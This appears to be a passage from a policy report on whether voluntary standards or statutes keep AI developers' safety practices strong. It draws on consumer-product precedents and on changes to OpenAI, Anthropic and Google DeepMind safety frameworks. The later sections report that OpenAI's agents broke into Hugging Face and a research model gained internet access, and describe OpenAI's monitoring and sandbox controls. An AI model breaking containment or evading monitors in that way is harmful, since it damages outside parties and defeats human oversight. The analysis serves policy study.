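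The association revised the standard seven times after 1996, and one revision ended the sale of most ready-made blinds with dangerous cords. But manufacturers moved more slowly on custom blinds, where change would have cost them more, and they presented their main improvement in the same month that the commission proposed a rule. The timing suggests that the threat of a rule mattered, though the association may already have been planning the revision. The history looks less like excess inertia than like the version of the developers' game in which firms don't want the better test because it costs too much.

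### Chests of drawers

The same commission was more successful with chests of drawers, which can tip over onto children who climb them. The standards organisation ASTM first published a voluntary standard in 2000. For years, its main test for a climbing child was to hang a 50-pound weight from one open drawer. The other drawers were closed and empty, and the chest stood on a hard floor. Real chests often stand on carpet, with clothes in them and several drawers open.

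In December 2022 Congress passed the STURDY Act, which required tests to account for carpet, loaded drawers, several open drawers at once and the moving weight of a child of up to 60 pounds. It also required the commission to make a voluntary standard mandatory if the standard met those conditions. ASTM published a stricter standard in February 2023, the commission adopted it in April, and it took effect on 1 September, about eight months after Congress's vote.

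Congress described the danger and left the details of the test to the committee. The committee had no reason to hold out for a weaker standard, because the commission would then have had to write its own rule. A legislature could try something similar with AI by listing what a test for biological-weapons risk must cover and asking NIST or a standards body to design it. This would be harder because experts disagree about which test results show that a model is dangerous, whereas anyone can see whether a chest has fallen over.

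### Statutes can lock in a baseline too

Defenders of voluntary standards reply that laws are at least as hard to change. Computing thresholds are their best example. If the computation needed to produce a dangerous ability halves every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, when the law passed could be reproduced with about 3 × 10^24 five years later. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model without becoming subject to the Act.

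The threshold may also come to cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California's yearly review of its definitions should reveal both problems, but only the legislature can correct them. The European Commission can adjust the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation, which should be quicker.

Binding rules can also forbid improvements. US car regulations dating from 1967 required headlights to have separate high and low beams. In 2013 Toyota asked the federal regulator to allow headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Carmakers were already selling these in Europe, but the regulator didn't change its rule until February 2022, after Congress had ordered it to. Toyota could have ignored a voluntary standard that was just as out of date.

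Most AI safety statutes don't work that way, because a company may do more than they require. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from testing more thoroughly, and complying with a statute, like following custom, doesn't usually rule out a negligence claim. A federal ceiling wouldn't stop companies from doing more either, but it would stop states from requiring them to. If the federal duties turned out to be weak, only Congress or a federal agency could strengthen them, and no state could show that a stricter version was workable.

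### When a weak baseline is likely to last

The evidence suggests that voluntary standards are more likely to lock in weak safety practices under some conditions than others, but it doesn't support a general rule that they do.

| Condition | Baseline likely to stay weak | Baseline likely to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from a stricter standard | Mostly people outside the industry | The firms or their customers |
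| Legal effect of meeting the standard | Ends liability, or stops a regulator from acting | Counts as one piece of evidence |
| What happens if the committee does little | Nothing | An agency or legislature writes a stricter rule |
| Evidence that the standard is failing | Rare, disputed or secret | Frequent and public |
| What states may require | No more than federal law | More than federal law |

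Conditions are fairly good for improving a weak standard for a chatbot used by banks, because the banks can observe many of its mistakes and ask for a better standard next year. Hiring software is a harder case, because employers choose it and rejected applicants bear the harm. But applicants can sue under discrimination law, and investigators can measure how often the software rejects older people.

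Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons do badly on the first and fourth conditions, because the potential victims aren't customers and a weak test may look adequate until a disaster happens. Lock-in is therefore a serious risk, but meeting ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't currently free a frontier developer from liability, and states can still pass stricter laws. The danger would be much greater if Congress barred states from requiring more and also let a certificate count as proof of reasonable care. A developer could then satisfy the law with a limit it had chosen, and the courts and the states would have lost their main ways of demanding a better one.

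## What AI companies did when their anchors moved

When Scotland stopped paying its doctors for meeting targets, England kept paying, so researchers could compare the two and see what effect the payments had. Nobody has such a clean comparison for AI companies. No state has repealed a frontier AI law, so the most direct test of how SB 53 affects developers' practices hasn't happened yet. Much else changed between 2023 and 2026, including the president, the competition and the models, and most of what outsiders know about the companies' response comes from the companies. This evidence can rule out a few simple explanations, but it can't show how much a standard or a statute affects what companies do.

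### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangers, protect the models' weights, and report what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

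*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Two researchers answered every question independently, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

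The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, because the companies had not promised to publish their security measures and had good reasons not to describe them in detail.

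A company can score well on a promise that didn't change what it did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want buyers to know what their products can do. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them made no models that produced either. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. Most of these practices might have passed the counterfactual test because they never depended on the promise.

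The political anchor moved in January 2025, when Biden left office and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The new administration didn't cancel the commitments, but it had little reason to ask about them. The data end three weeks before the change. OpenAI (2025) was still reporting on voluntary commitments in February 2025, when it published an update on promises it had made at earlier international summits. But it timed the update for a summit in Paris, where other governments would be present. Someone could now ask the same 30 questions about 2026 to see which practices continued after the administration that requested them left office.

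### The accord of September 2026

Trump obtained his own promises from six AI companies on 29 September 2026, when they signed the voluntary accord he called "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

Oversight of the accord went to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

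For two months the accord had no dates. The task force then met the companies, and on 3 December the White House published these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe; choose an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards; try to have independent directors meet and review whether it is complying |

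The dates are an improvement on 2023 because a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve and still have no findings a year later.

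It will also be hard to tell whether the accord caused any of this. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking or had promised some of the steps. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028 anyway, and the House bill would require one nationally. So if all six companies have auditors by January, the accord will deserve credit mainly for the timing. We would learn more about what "morally binding" means if a company missed the deadline and nothing happened to it.

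The threat of regulation behind the accord was also weak. The histories of window blinds and chests of drawers suggest that an industry moves faster when a regulator is ready to act if it doesn't. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. The companies may have been thinking more about the public, since the midterms were five weeks away and many voters were worried about AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the risks would fall only with strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

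### Changes to the developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is easier to follow over time than a White House pledge, because developers publish new versions and usually explain them.

| Date | Developer | Dropped or made conditional | Added | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion left the framework; safeguards may loosen if a rival releases a dangerous model | More detail on when safeguards are good enough | More capable models; rivals' conduct |
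| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Nothing obvious | Harmful manipulation; explicit decisions on acceptable risk | Matching precautions to the severity of risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause even if rivals did not | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Rivals had not followed; governments had not acted |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Nothing obvious | A separate framework for legal duties | SB 53 and the EU's code of practice |
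| August 2026 | OpenAI | Nothing obvious | Wider monitoring and stricter isolation of models | The Hugging Face attack; a model's hacking abilities |

Both developers that loosened a promise cited their rivals as the reason. No developer cited a standard as the reason for a change, although OpenAI's May document mentions several standards. These explanations are the developers' own, and rivals are convenient to blame. But if the explanations are even roughly true, competition weakened the frameworks more than any repeal did, since no law requiring a framework had been repealed.

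#### OpenAI and the clause about rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version of its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

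The change from "medium" to "high" was smaller than it sounds. The original version, from December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 version rates what a model can do before safeguards are applied. OpenAI still bars the release of a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The same model, with the same safeguards and the same danger to the public, could therefore be rated "medium" under the old version and "high" under the new one.

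The clause about rivals loosens OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, though it promises to confirm first that the risk has changed. One careless developer could therefore lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards. This resembles the developers' game with two safety tests, except that here each company watches for the other to lower its safeguards.

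A weaker threat of regulation could also explain the timing. OpenAI published the new version seven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. But the company had also been using the first version for 16 months, long enough to find out what didn't work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that safety would increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards.

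#### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in Version 3, published in February 2026. Anthropic now expects to delay development only under narrower conditions, which include being ahead of its competitors. The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

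SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise in its scaling policy. The law did not prevent this because Anthropic had kept that policy voluntary. The company had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet its duties in California, and it could drop the promise without changing that document.

Anthropic's reasons for the retreat would have applied equally without SB 53, and a promise to pause unilaterally gets harder to keep as rivals catch up, so the episode doesn't show that the law caused the retreat. But it counts against the hope that a law on frameworks will hold a company to the strictest promise it has made. At most, SB 53 holds a company to the promises in the framework it publishes to comply.

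#### OpenAI writes a second framework

OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. It announced a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

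In this document, OpenAI defines severe harm partly with SB 53's figures for deaths and property damage, and it adopts SB 53's deadline for publishing important changes. Its legal department oversees the updates. If California and the EU both repealed their rules, OpenAI would have little reason to keep the document, and its practices would again depend on a framework it can rewrite whenever it likes.

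Harmful manipulation is the best example of what a law added, although the resulting commitment was limited. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. It returned to the subject in May 2026 because the EU's code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI set three tiers of danger for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and did not restore a full set of tests.

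Elsewhere the wording gives some support to critics who expect companies to promise little in enforceable frameworks. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, and "may" run lighter tests between full assessments. But it firmly promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards, though it sets that limit itself. The earlier framework also had qualifications, so the document doesn't show that SB 53 made OpenAI more cautious about what it promises.

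OpenAI describes its approach to AI risk as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, which commits it to nothing in particular. For information security, the same document refers to certification under ISO 27001 and outside audits of its controls. Corporate customers have asked suppliers for security certificates for years but have only begun to ask about AI. The difference fits the view that a standard constrains a company when its customers care about that standard.

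#### Google DeepMind, and a team that may have gone

Google DeepMind added more than it removed. Its September 2025 revision described fuller risk assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels for some kinds of risk. The EU's code also requires developers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and Google had agreed to sign it in summer 2025. European law may therefore have influenced the September revision, whatever reasons the company gave. Google could also have arrived at the idea on its own, because such decisions are ordinary practice in other dangerous industries.

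Comparing the texts of safety frameworks can miss the most important changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, a reader who compared only the published frameworks would have seen no weakening. The work may have continued under a different arrangement if OpenAI is right. An auditor with access to staff lists and test records could settle the dispute quickly, but outsiders without that access cannot.

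### Employers after Colorado's repeal

Colorado's original AI Act would have required most deployers to run a risk programme and assess their systems every year. After the legislature replaced it in May 2026, lawyers advised clients who had built such programmes to reuse them for the new Act and as evidence of care in discrimination cases. The advice was sensible, but no public survey or company statement seems to show whether clients followed it.

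The silence isn't surprising. Under the original Act, an employer would have kept its impact assessments in its own files and shown them to the attorney general on request. Employers that started early had no reason to tell the public, and they have even less reason to do so if they have since stopped.

Colorado is also a poor test of durability, since the state never enforced the Act. The worked example of the safety control suggests that many companies would have waited to see whether the law survived, and those that did benefited from the 2025 postponement. An employer with no programme in 2027 may have dropped one or never had one. A useful survey would have to ask when the company began its programme, how much it spent before and after May 2026, and whether another state's law or a customer's contract required the same work.

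New York City gives a rough idea of how much visible testing a law on hiring software can produce while in force. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Many of the others may have been complying, because the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover their software. But if few employers in Colorado had begun testing either, the repeal there stopped less testing than a comparison of the two Acts would suggest.

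Employers may have kept their programmes for reasons other than a standard. An employer that follows NIST's framework in 2027 could be doing so because discrimination law still applies, or because the person who built the programme still works there.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI changed its practices faster in the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face than in the first half of 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. This order of events helps separate the possible causes.

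| Date | Outside event or discovery | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Halts research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra, an unreleased model, may have critical hacking abilities | Monitors every use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
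| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| End of September | California subpoenas OpenAI | |
| 16 November | California sues | Announces that four outside groups will assess it from within |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had changed by August. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Models that run untrusted code now work in stronger sandboxes, and a break-in at one point is no longer supposed to be enough to reach the internet.

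The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at each token (a small piece of text). They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

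#### What the attack revealed

OpenAI already had a framework for California and a security programme built on ISO standards when the attack happened. In May it had written that model execution was "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models could send little or nothing out of their test environment. That may have described the design accurately, but in August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

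The attack exposed this gap within days, but neither anchor had. SB 53 doesn't require the state to inspect a company's test environments, and a security audit may look at only a sample of controls. OpenAI learned of the problem from the attack, but that doesn't show that laws and standards had no effect on its practices. If a legal duty had prevented a different accident in the spring, the table would have no date for it.

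The August measures weren't enough either, since a research model gained some internet access a month later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* states that after the second pause, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

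#### A promise that may have held

Besides the attack, an earlier promise by OpenAI is a serious possible explanation. In its Preparedness Framework, the company had promised to require safeguards during development, not just before release, if a model under development reached the "Critical" level. In early August, Astra seemed likely to reach that level. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was sure enough to rate Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to get that rating.

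In August, OpenAI cited the attack and the threshold, but no law or outside standard. So OpenAI could have been keeping a purely voluntary promise when that was difficult. It didn't use the clause about rivals to get out of the promise, though it isn't clear that any rival's release would have allowed it to. But the promise was also unusually hard to break that month, because the press, state officials and Hugging Face were all watching. A better test would be a developer whose model crosses a threshold when nothing has gone wrong and a competitor is about to launch.

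Self-interest also explains part of it. A developer whose agents can break out of a test can lose its own data and research, and it may have to compensate whoever the agents attack. OpenAI would have had reason to improve its sandboxes even without a framework.

#### Did the lawsuit matter?

Both training pauses began before California's subpoena, and OpenAI announced its new monitoring nearly three months before the lawsuit, so the simplest version of the claim that California forced OpenAI to act is wrong. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four outside groups as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI announced the arrangement on the day California sued, but four such agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate. The subpoena could have sped up the negotiations.

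Fear of a lawsuit could still have influenced OpenAI earlier. Its lawyers would have known in July that the company faced possible claims under laws much older than SB 53, and that an energetic response is useful evidence in court. Readers can't tell from public statements how much this mattered, because a company has good reason not to write that it improved its safety measures for fear of being sued.

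SB 53's fines are too small to explain the response. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors. If that computing cost $500 million a year (an invented figure), monitoring would cost $100 million, or 100 times the maximum fine for one violation. The attack, the hacking threshold and the broader legal danger all seem more important than the fines, but they arrived within a few weeks of one another, and one company's experience isn't enough to separate their effects.

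#### Will the new safeguards last?

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". That week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. No statute yet requires this. OpenAI described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star".

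Some of the new safeguards will probably survive because removing them would take work. Once engineers have rebuilt a research cluster so that it has no route to the internet, leaving it that way takes relatively little effort, although researchers may complain that it slows them down. Monitoring is easier to cut back, much as coal plants ran their pollution equipment less when permits became cheap. It uses some of OpenAI's computing power on every run, and a competitor that monitored less could use that power to build a better model.

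It will therefore matter which document OpenAI puts the monitoring in. The company has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. If the 30-minute alerts go only into that framework, OpenAI can drop them as Anthropic dropped its pause. If OpenAI also puts them into the document it published for California, it will have to keep them or announce the change and explain why, and it will risk a fine if it drops them without doing so.
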